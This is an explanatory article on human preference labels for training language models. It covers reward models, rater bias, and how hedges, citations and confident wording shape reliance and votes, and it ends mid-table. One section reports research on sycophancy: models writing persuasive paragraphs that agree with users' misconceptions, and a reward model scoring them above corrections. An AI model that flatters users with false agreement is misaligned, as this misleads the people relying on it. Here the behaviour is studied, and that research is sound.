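# Bias in human preference labels: what raters rely on, how far they agree, and how order and brand affect their choices

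## What does a preference label record, and how does a reward model learn from it?

Developers build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, in stages. The model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but following a person's instructions is a different task from continuing a web page, so later stages shape how the model answers. Much of that shaping relies on human choices. A rater (also called an "annotator" or "labeler" in much of the literature) reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. This task is called a pairwise comparison, and its recorded outcome is a preference label. The developer then uses these labels to adjust the model to produce more answers like the chosen ones. Preference labels are also used to rank finished models. Visitors to Arena, a public site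 formerly called Chatbot Arena, compare responses from two models, and the site turns their votes into a leaderboard.

The best-known training method that uses these labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to video games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds to pick the better one. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to reward with a hand-written rule. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. Raters preferred responses from a small InstructGPT model to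 responses from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

### From the screen to the stored label

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky red at sunset?" One response explains it in two sentences, and the other takes four paragraphs in a very confident tone. A rater reads both with the project's instructions in mind and clicks on the one they prefer.

Raters' options vary between projects. Christiano and colleagues let contractors choose either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them, and left the pairs they could not compare out of the dataset. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine responses. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so one task yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a public dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, raters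 chose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked that neither response was valid. The researchers allowed no ties because they wanted raters to look harder at small differences.

Three to five raters judged each of these pairs independently, and Wang and colleagues combined their votes into one label. They coded the votes from −3 (Response 1 much better) to 3 (Response 2 much better), with no zero, kept the three votes closest to one another, and rounded the average. If four raters gave the sunset pair 1, 1, 2 and −2, they would drop the −2, average the rest to get 1.33, and label the pair "Response 2 is slightly better". Votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would leave −1, 2 and 3, which are too far apart, so they would discard the pair. They would also discard a pair with votes of −1, −1 and 1 because its average rounds to zero, even though two of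 the three raters favoured Response 1. They removed 10% of the tasks for wide disagreement and the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

Most developers discard the strength of the preference as well. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, almost everyone reduces graded comparisons to a chosen response and a rejected one before training. What remains is a triple: the prompt, the winner and the loser. It has no field for who the rater was, how long they spent, whether they checked any facts, or why they chose as they did. (*HelpSteer2-Preference* is unusual in including written reasons.)

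Those missing circumstances still affect the label, and the instructions are the clearest example. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prioritise helpfulness to the user when collecting training labels, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. If a user requested something dangerous, a rater who followed both sets of instructions could give opposite labels to the same pair of responses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgements made under instructions, cultural context and time pressure, rather than ground truth like that in a mathematical dataset.

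### From choices to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

A label identifies a winner, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each response. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ for that prompt. The score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$, and the difference between the two scores is the margin. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The constant $e$ is about 2.718.

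Suppose the short sunset answer scores 2 and the long one scores 1. The margin is 1, $e^{-1}$ is 0.368, and 1/1.368 is 0.73, so the model predicts that raters choose the short answer 73% of the time. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their own raters averaged zero. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to chess players' Elo ratings, where the gap between two players predicts how often one beats the other. A margin of 1 is a gap of about 174 points on the standard Elo scale.

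When each response has a single score, the margins between scores add up. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each margin is 1, so the margin between A and C must be 2 and A must beat C 88% of the time. Real choices may not follow this rule. Lambert notes that when the options are complex, people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a pattern that no set of single scores can reproduce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls the Bradley-Terry model "a local approximation to a complex feedback process" and adds that using the model does not imply that human values are literally a single number.

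### How the reward model learns the scores

Nobody observes $r$ directly, so developers estimate it. They take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the result to make the recorded choices probable. This is the reward model. For one stored comparison, its loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

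where $y_w$ is the response that won, $y_l$ is the one that lost, $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward model, $r_\theta$ is the score it computes with them, and log is the natural logarithm. Training reduces the average of this loss over the whole dataset. The loss is small when the winner already has the higher score and large when the loser does:

| Margin in favour of response A | Predicted chance that a rater picks A | Loss if the label is A | Loss if the label is B |
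|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each label pushes the margin towards the response that won, with a force equal to the probability the reward model gave to the other outcome. At a margin of 1 in favour of A, a label for A pushes the margin up by 0.27 units, and a label for B pushes it down by 0.73. If 100 raters judge the same pair and 73 choose A, the upward pushes total 73 × 0.27, or 19.7, and the downward pushes total 27 × 0.73, also 19.7, so the margin settles at 1. The reward model therefore learns the proportion in which raters split, regardless of whether the 73 were right.

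Hardly any pairs get a hundred votes, and many get only one, so the reward model has to pool evidence across pairs through whatever the winning responses have in common. The choice of pairs is therefore important. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the labels may teach coarse preferences about format or refusal and nothing about subtle truthfulness, while pairs that are too similar produce noisy and expensive labels.

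Reward models predict raters' choices better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they are still often wrong. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters whose labels they were trained on.

### From reward model to trained model

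The last step of RLHF needs no raters at all. The language model generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts and generated responses, is

$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

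where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gave it before this step began, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from that starting point. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those that raters judged. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on 31,000 prompts without a single human label, so everything the raters contributed had to come through the reward model's scores.

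Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the same triples without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the best solution to the problem above implies a score for every response, equal to $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the loser's score from the winner's cancels the prompt term, so the developer can replace $r_\theta$ in the reward model's loss with the first term of this score and train the language model directly on the labels. Because DPO uses the same loss, it also makes the Bradley-Terry assumption.

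### What the reward model takes as input

A standard reward model is pointwise, meaning it takes one prompt and one response and outputs one score. The training loss compares the scores of two responses, but the network computes each score separately. Its input doesn't include the competing response, the position in which the rater saw this one, or the rater's identity. Nor does it include the name of the model or company that wrote the response, unless the response mentions it. A pointwise reward model therefore cannot learn a rule such as "prefer the response on the left". Position and brand can still affect it indirectly, by changing which response the dataset lists as the winner.

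Pairwise reward models instead take the prompt and both responses together and return the probability that one response beats the other. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) describes this design as more expressive than a pointwise model. In principle, it can represent circular preferences, which a model that gives each response a single score cannot. However, the order of the responses becomes part of the input. If the training data always list the winner first, a pairwise model can reduce its loss almost to zero by choosing the first response regardless of the text. Developers guard against this by shuffling the order, as in *RLHF Workflow* (2024), or by adding a copy of each pair with the order reversed and the label changed to match, as Wang and colleagues did for one of their models.

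Pairwise reward models can be very sensitive to the order of the responses. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that one such model, RRM-7B, scored 75.8 or 29.6 on the same instruction-following benchmark, depending on that order. LLM judges, language models that developers prompt to compare responses in place of a human rater, also read one response before the other and have the same weakness. Some developers use both pointwise and pairwise models. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chatbot system that uses pointwise scores to guide reinforcement learning and both kinds of model to estimate how often a new version beats an old one.

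### Label noise and systematic bias

Label noise is error that favours no particular kind of response. For example, a rater may mean to pick the shorter answer but hit the wrong button. Over thousands of comparisons, such slips help long answers about as often as short ones. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this in their reward model by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the predicted chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring response is 71% instead of 73% when the margin is 1, and it never exceeds 95%, however large the margin.

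Systematic bias is error that repeatedly favours the same feature, position or source. For example, raters may keep picking confident answers because the tone makes them seem correct, even when they are wrong. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that mistakes can be correlated across raters. They give the example of raters who have to select text that satisfies certain constraints and come to prefer evasive answers. Adding more raters with the same bias does not cancel it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model is likely to learn these systematic errors, whereas neural networks often tolerate a good deal of random error.

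### Three assumptions behind the method

Treating labels as a measure of what people want requires assumptions beyond the Bradley-Terry formula. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*: that each rater has a preference about the responses, that the task captures it, and that combining the votes of raters who disagree recovers the true signal.

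The assumption that a rater already has a preference is safest when one response is plainly better, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons are like this. They doubt the assumption for value-laden or unfamiliar questions, where a rater may have no view until asked to choose. Survey research gives some support to this doubt, since people often answer the same political question differently months later.

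A rater can also hold a firm preference that the task fails to capture. "Helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, and each can apply their own meaning consistently. Raters also usually work with prompts that somebody else wrote, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater could interpret a prompt differently from what its author intended.

The loss function merges conflicting labels even when nobody computes a majority or an average. The 73–27 split could come from raters who all lean mildly towards the short answer and would each choose it about three times in four, or from two camps, 73% who always want the short answer and 27% who always want the long one. The Bradley-Terry model assigns a margin of 1 in both cases, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards short answers for everyone. Ouyang and colleagues describe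 InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their raters and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

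## How do raters decide which response they would rely on?

Suppose a rater compares two answers to "What is the capital of Palau?" One is "It's Koror." The other is "I'm not sure, but I think it's Ngerulmud." The capital is Ngerulmud, and Koror is the largest town. A rater who doesn't know this can still choose one, but the choice may depend on the question they are asked. If asked which response is correct, they have to guess or look it up. If asked which one they would rely on, they may well choose Koror, because that answer comes without a warning. If asked which is better, they could choose either, depending on whether they value directness or candour more.

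Preference projects usually ask raters which response is better. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected votes on chatbots that search the web. They explicitly treat the winning response as the one that better suits the user, not as the objectively correct one.

Reliance means acting on a response without checking it, so it depends on the cost of checking as well as on belief. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs 1 point, and looking it up always gives the right answer but costs $c$ points of effort. If a person thinks a response has probability $p$ of being right, relying on it is worth $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, and looking it up is worth $1 - c$. Relying is the better choice when

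$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{2}$$

If checking takes little effort, with $c = 0.2$, the person should rely only on answers they think are more than 90% likely to be right. If $c = 1$, the threshold falls to 50%. Two people can therefore be equally confident in a response but differ in whether they rely on it. A rater can also prefer a response for its length, tone or layout, regardless of $p$.

### The trivia game with Marvin

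In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues measured how much wording alone affects reliance. They asked people in the United States to name the capital cities that players of the trivia site Sporcle found hardest, so that few participants would know the answers. An AI agent named Marvin offered help with each question, and participants chose either to rely on it or to look up the answer themselves later.

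In the first experiment, 25 participants each saw 106 questions with only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I'm certain it's..." or "I think it's...", and not the answer itself. They relied on Marvin 89.4% of the time after confident wording, 86.3% after plain statements such as "The answer is...", and 9.5% after a hedge. Leaving out the hedge therefore raised reliance almost as much as expressing certainty did.

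Models also usually produced plain statements. When Zhou and colleagues gave exam questions to nine models available in 2023 without asking about certainty, no more than 5% of the answers contained any wording about confidence. When the researchers asked for such wording, the models used confident wording more often than hedges, and 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

In three further experiments, each with 25 new participants, people saw complete answers, got feedback after each choice and were scored over 50 rounds. They gained 1 point for relying on a right answer, lost 1 point for relying on a wrong one, and scored 0 for looking it up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so always relying on Marvin would also give a total of 0. Participants could score above 0 only by working out when to rely on Marvin, and the main clue was the wording of the answers.

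| Setting | How Marvin used confident wording and hedges | Right choices in rounds 1–20 | Right choices in rounds 21–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Confident when right, hedged when wrong | 97% over all 50 rounds | 97% over all 50 rounds |
| Overconfident | The same, except for five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | The same, except for five hedged right answers in the first 20 rounds | 66% | 98% |

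In the calibrated setting, participants quickly learned to follow the wording. After 20 rounds they relied on 99% of confident answers and about 1% of hedged ones.

The design of the overconfident setting explains the low figure of 76%. The reported proportions imply that the first 20 rounds contained about 15 confident answers, 10 right and 5 wrong, and 5 hedged answers, all wrong. A player who accepted every confident answer and looked up every hedged one would choose correctly in 15 of the 20 rounds, or 75%, and gain 5 points, compared with none for looking everything up. Zhou and colleagues describe participants as overreliant because they accepted 81% of the confident answers when only 66% were right. Under this scoring rule, though, someone who can't tell which confident answers are right does best by accepting all of them.

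The later rounds are stronger evidence of harm. Marvin's wording was now perfectly informative, yet participants who had seen five confident mistakes made the right choice only 86% of the time, while those who had seen five needless hedges recovered to 98%. One possible reason is that a confident mistake lost the player a point, while a needless hedge only made them miss a gain. Zhou and colleagues' claim that confident mistakes made participants slightly more willing to rely on hedged answers is doubtful. They report that participants did so 9% of the time, against 3% in the first experiment, but their table gives 9.5% for the first experiment.

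These groups are small, and the researchers removed the worst-performing 20% of participants to screen out careless clicking. The precaution is reasonable, but it probably makes the remaining players look better at using the wording than a typical group is.

### The same words from a different system

In a follow-up, *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a phrase has the same effect in different contexts. They recruited 50 participants for each of three experiments and had each participant interact with at least two agents, to compare that person's choices across agents. Participants again saw only the opening words of each reply.

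One experiment tested how often participants relied on phrases of moderate confidence, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...". One agent mixed these with confident phrases, and the other mixed them with hedges. Participants relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time when they came from the confident agent and 57.4% when they came from the hesitant one. (The paper's text gives 49% and 54%, which is the same gap.) "I'm pretty sure" sounds more doubtful after a run of "I'm certain" than after a run of "it could be".

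The participants nevertheless rated the hesitant agent as less competent, at 2.45 out of 5 against 3.35 for the confident one, and only 39.8% were willing to work with it again, against 74% for the confident one. So people relied less on the moderate statements of the agent they preferred. In a pairwise comparison, raters may read "I'm pretty sure" as doubt when the other response contains no hedges, but the experiment did not test this.

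Another experiment added greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" to half of one agent's replies. Ratings of warmth rose by 33%, but reliance rose by only 1.7% on average. The paper's summary also reports that people rely 30% more on systems they see as more competent. That figure comes from comparing groups of participants according to how their view of the agent changed, so it shows that perceived competence and reliance are correlated, not that a greeting raises reliance by 30%.

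The third experiment varied the subject. The table shows how often participants relied on each kind of wording:

| Wording | College mathematics | Abstract algebra | Philosophy | World religion | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 90.1% | 87.0% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Moderate | 58.5% | 59.8% | 52.7% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Hedged | 14.6% | 12.0% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 7.3% |

Participants were roughly twice as likely to rely on a hedged answer in mathematics as in the other subjects. The pattern is less clear for confident wording, since participants relied on confident answers more often in philosophy than in algebra. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people think of computers as good at calculation and extend that view to language models. Raters can penalize the same hedge differently in a mathematics dataset than in a legal one.

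### Hedges in complete answers

The trivia games give participants very little to judge by besides wording. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used a more realistic task. Its 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked, including the internet. Most also saw answers from a fictional search assistant. The researchers based these on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, including links, and chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

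Participants were split into four groups. One had no assistant, and another saw the assistant's answers without hedges. In the other two, half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but..."). The hedged answers were chosen at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether an answer was wrong.

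| Group | Final answer matched the assistant's | Final answer was correct | Wish to use the assistant (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No assistant | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked |

Compared with the group that saw no hedges, people who saw first-person hedges were more accurate by about nine percentage points but wanted to use the assistant less. Both differences were statistically significant, while those for impersonal hedges were not. If raters choose between responses partly by which assistant they would like to use, they could mark down first-person hedges even though these help them avoid errors. This is an inference, because Kim and colleagues didn't ask anyone to choose between two responses.

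People who didn't see the assistant's answer still reached it 58.4% of the time (last row), so some of the 80.9% would have given the same answer anyway. This makes agreement an indirect measure of reliance, and comparing the groups is more informative than any single percentage.

Most of the benefit came from questions that the assistant got wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge on a wrong answer raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, while a hedge on a right answer lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%. When the assistant was wrong and didn't hedge, the first-person group's 43.6% was still higher than the 33.0% of the group that never saw a hedge, which suggests that hedges on some answers made people more careful about the rest. This breakdown was exploratory, unlike the preregistered main comparisons. Participants with no assistant were the most accurate, but the assistant was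 wrong half the time, so this result is a poor guide to the value of current systems.

The participants' explanations may show why the first-person form worked better. People who saw "I'm not sure" were more likely to attribute the doubt to the assistant's own limitations (20.7%, against 7.4% for the impersonal "It's not clear"), while those who saw the impersonal form more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. A few people in these groups thought the hedge was meant to avoid liability or make the assistant seem thoughtful, which would give them little reason to check the answer.

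### Hedges in other languages

A hedge can also affect reliance less in one language than in another. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual participants each for French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language. As in the earlier games, each question came with the opening words of a reply.

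Participants relied on confident wording 54.5% of the time in French, 61.9% in German, 66.3% in English and 78.9% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers customarily hedge more, and models do too: 59% of the certainty phrases that GPT-4o produced in Japanese were hedges, while 96% of those in English expressed moderate or strong confidence. Readers seem to treat a hedge as a weaker sign of doubt when hedging is normal, much as participants in the REL-A.I. experiment interpreted "I'm pretty sure" by comparing it with how the agent usually spoke.

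To estimate the resulting risk, Rathi and colleagues multiplied the rate of reliance on confident wording by the share of a model's confident answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives 7.5% in English (66.3% × 11.3%) and 11.7% in Japanese (78.9% × 14.9%). The calculation assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong answers, which is plausible when they see only "I'm certain it's...", but less so when they can read an argument and notice a flaw. It also combines reliance on answers to geography trivia with error rates on exam questions across many subjects. The comparison between languages is therefore more useful than the exact percentages, and developers have reason not to assume that an English instruction about hedging will work the same way for raters in Japan.

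### From trivia games to paid labelling

The trivia games show that wording can have a very large effect when people have nothing else to judge. In the first Marvin experiment, the gap between confident wording and hedges was about 80 percentage points. When Kim and colleagues let people read the whole answer, impersonal hedges lowered agreement on the answers containing them from 84.7% to 70.9%. First-person hedges lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The measures differ, so the gaps are not strictly comparable, but one would expect a smaller effect when people can also judge an answer's content. Checking a medical question also takes minutes, whereas choosing "look it up" in the game takes one click.

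Paid raters are in a third situation. They see two complete responses and can choose one without believing it. They often know something about the subject, whereas the game's designers picked questions that participants could not answer. Scores in both sets of trivia games had no effect on participants' pay, but a rater paid by the task loses money by stopping to check. This raises $c$ in the formula above and makes it more tempting to go by appearances.

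The direction of the effect probably carries over to labelling, but the 80-point gap does not. Zhou and colleagues found a bias against hedged text in public preference datasets, but it was far smaller than the gap in their game. The result for plain statements is the most likely to matter in labelling. A rater who doesn't know the answer may read an unhedged mistake as confident, even if it makes no explicit claim to certainty.

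Newer experiments measure reliance on complete answers and track people's behavior more closely. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) adapts the measures of Kim and colleagues and also logs whether participants follow the model's links or search for themselves. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) gives participants a chatbot that is right half the time and examines possible reasons they accept or verify an answer, including the warmth of the conversation. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) includes an experiment with 604 people that measures reliance as agreement with the system and also records accuracy. All three study whether people accept an answer from one system. A direct test for preference labels would give raters the same pairs of responses, ask some raters which is better and others which they would act on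 without checking, and count how often the two groups favor different responses.

### Citations as a second cue

Citations let raters check a response, but raters can also treat them as a sign of quality without checking them. In the medical experiment, participants opened at least one of the assistant's links on about a third of the questions, yet they reported using their own reading of the linked sources on about two-thirds. One participant described treating a link's title as confirmation when it agreed with the answer.

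In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Participants reported more trust when an answer had citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations reported less trust. They may have lost trust after finding a bad source, or they may have checked because they already distrusted the answer.

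Reported trust is still not a preference label. Search Arena, a section of the Arena site for models that search the web, collected actual votes. Between March and May 2025, visitors asked their own questions, read responses from two unnamed models and cast more than 12,000 votes. Miroyan and colleagues analysed the votes with an extended Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 d_1 + \gamma_2 d_2 + \dots\big)$$

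Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the overall strengths of the two models, each $d$ is the difference between the responses in one feature, such as the number of citations, and each $\gamma$ is the weight that best fits the votes. The researchers normalised the features. Citation count had a weight of 0.209, which means that when two models are equally strong, a response one normalised unit ahead in citations wins 55% of the time instead of 50%. The weight for length was 0.334, which corresponds to a 58% win rate.

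An automated pipeline then checked whether the citations in about 800 conversations supported the text. It split the responses into separate claims, fetched each cited page and classified the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29, which corresponds to a 57.2% win rate, and irrelevant citations had a weight of 0.27, which corresponds to 56.7%. Users seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. The weight for contradicting citations was not statistically significant.

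Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. A response that makes more claims has room for more citations of every kind, and a user may like it for the claims rather than the citations. Irrelevant citations could also be hard to spot. The researchers describe sources that are only loosely related to the topic, and claims that go slightly beyond what the page says. A user would have to open the page and read it closely to notice these problems.

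Users also favoured responses that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia (a weight of −0.071). Judging by some of the losing responses, Wikipedia articles were often too broad, or out of date for questions about recent events. For one question about sports news, the winning response cited a news outlet. It is sensible to prefer a more focused or current source, so favouring particular citations is not always a bias.

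### Researchers who vote on scientific answers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method but found a different result. Its site compares answers to questions about the scientific literature, and its initial voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.155 and irrelevant or contradicting ones had a weight of −0.154, which correspond to winning 54% and 46% of the time when the two models are equally strong. Citation count had a weight of only 0.039.

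| Feature of the response | Weight in Search Arena | Weight in SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (counted together with contradicting ones) |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and separated the number of citations from their diversity. They measured diversity by Shannon entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of a response's citations that go to source $i$. A response with eight citations scores 0 if they all go to one paper, 2 if they are split evenly among four papers, and 3 if each goes to a different paper.

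An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in diversity went with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, while the same increase in the difference in citation count went with a 3.5-point lower chance. Each figure holds the other feature constant, along with length and the amount of unique content. "Fewer but more diverse" therefore means that, for a given diversity, raters disliked extra citations, such as repeated references to papers already cited. It does not mean that they dislike long reading lists, because adding a new paper raises both diversity and citation count, and the net effect could go either way.

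Citation count has opposite signs in this analysis and the original one, even though both use the same pool of votes. Hou and colleagues left out ties and responses without citations, and they controlled for more features. The change of sign is a reason not to conclude much from the original weight of 0.039. Their SciArena analysis doesn't measure whether a citation supports its claim, so it is not evidence for or against the finding that researchers reward correct attribution.

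The same pattern appeared in ResearchQA, a smaller dataset with 169 usable comparisons by people with or studying for PhDs. Diversity was associated with an 11.7-point higher chance of winning, and citation count with a 6.5-point lower chance. Mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list, which raters can see without opening any sources, were associated with a 10.1-point lower chance. All of these comparisons involve the same two models, so some of the apparent effect of citations could reflect other differences between the models.

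### Why the two arenas might differ

Expertise is the obvious explanation. A researcher may recognise a paper by its authors and year and know that it doesn't support the sentence, whereas a member of the public sees a link to an unfamiliar page. The SciArena voters also had training, and people who check references for a living may check them more.

But the sites differ in other ways. SciArena gives both models the same 30 passages, so neither can win by finding better material. In Search Arena the models do their own searching, and a longer list of sources may result from a better search. One model there won 63.9% of its comparisons when it retrieved a lot of web material and 57.6% when it retrieved less. Raters may therefore prefer answers with more citations partly because those answers are better. SciArena also removes bold text and bullet points, which leaves fewer superficial features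 to influence a vote.

Some of the gap may come from how the studies measured citations. SciArena puts irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, while Search Arena separates them. The studies also used different language models to classify citations, and one unit of citation count may not represent the same number of citations in both. The reversal from 0.27 to −0.154 is large enough to take seriously, but we can't tell from these two studies how much of it is due to the voters.

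An experiment could separate these explanations by replacing some of the correct citations in finished responses with irrelevant ones, then showing both versions to researchers and to the public. Project instructions could also make a difference. Hou and colleagues note that preference projects often leave the criteria for judging a response vague, and that even experts take shortcuts. They recommend giving raters explicit rules for assessing citations, and tools that display the relevant passage from each source. Such a tool lowers $c$ in the formula for reliance, because checking a citation takes a few seconds when the passage is already on the screen.

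## How often do raters prefer a response that is wrong?

To count wrong choices, researchers need pairs of responses in which they already know which one is better. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes pairs made by planting one to three mistakes, such as wrong dates or names, in one of two long factual answers while trying not to change its style. The three human raters called 18% of the comparisons ties. When they chose a winner, they chose the more accurate answer 76.83% of the time on average. Overall, about 63% of the ratings were right and 19% were wrong.

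A rater who picks the wrong answer may have missed the mistake, or may have noticed it and preferred that answer anyway, perhaps because it was clearer. Let $d$ be the chance that a rater notices the mistake, $g$ the chance of picking the wrong answer without noticing, and $v$ the chance of picking it despite noticing. Then

$$P(\text{wrong}) = (1-d)\,g + d\,v$$

If raters who notice the mistake always choose the accurate answer ($v = 0$) and the rest choose at random ($g = 0.5$), an error rate of 23% means that raters notice the mistake 54% of the time ($d = 0.54$). If they always notice it ($d = 1$), the same error rate means that they choose the wrong answer anyway 23% of the time ($v = 0.23$). The labels alone cannot distinguish these cases, which need different remedies. More time or better tools can raise $d$, while $v$ depends on what raters think they are supposed to judge. A researcher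 could separate the two by pointing out the mistake and asking again, since raters who then change their answer had probably missed it.

The three best-known studies of this problem, from 2023 and 2024, didn't include such a test. Their models are long out of date, so their error rates may not hold for current models, but the studies give a good idea of what makes a mistake hard to see.

### Persuasive answers to common misconceptions

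Raters who miss a mistake can choose correctly less than half the time if the wrong answer is more persuasive. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested an extreme case using 266 misconceptions, such as "climate change is a hoax" and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". They wrote prompts in which a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. A model then wrote one paragraph that corrected the user and another that was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with the user. To make the sycophantic paragraphs as convincing as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

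Five crowd workers compared each pair. They were asked which response was better and told not to check facts elsewhere. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. The paper charts these results by difficulty and gives no overall percentage. When raters chose wrongly, it was probably because they couldn't tell which paragraph was true. Flattery is an unlikely explanation, because the raters were not the users who held the misconceptions. The false paragraphs were the most persuasive of thousands, so the results are weak evidence of how often raters go wrong on ordinary responses. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the "misconceptions" may be true.

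The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, made similar mistakes. It scored the sycophantic paragraph above the full correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction was a single sentence such as "I don't think that's right", it scored the sycophantic paragraph higher 95% of the time. The 95% figure is harder to interpret, because a one-sentence denial is a poor answer even when it is true.

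### How confident wording hides factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo gave five models hidden instructions to write in different styles, and asked crowd workers to look for specific errors in the responses. They compared the crowd's findings with their own careful check of 300 responses. The table leaves out refusals.

| Hidden instruction to the model | Responses with a factual error, according to the crowd | According to the researchers |
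|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

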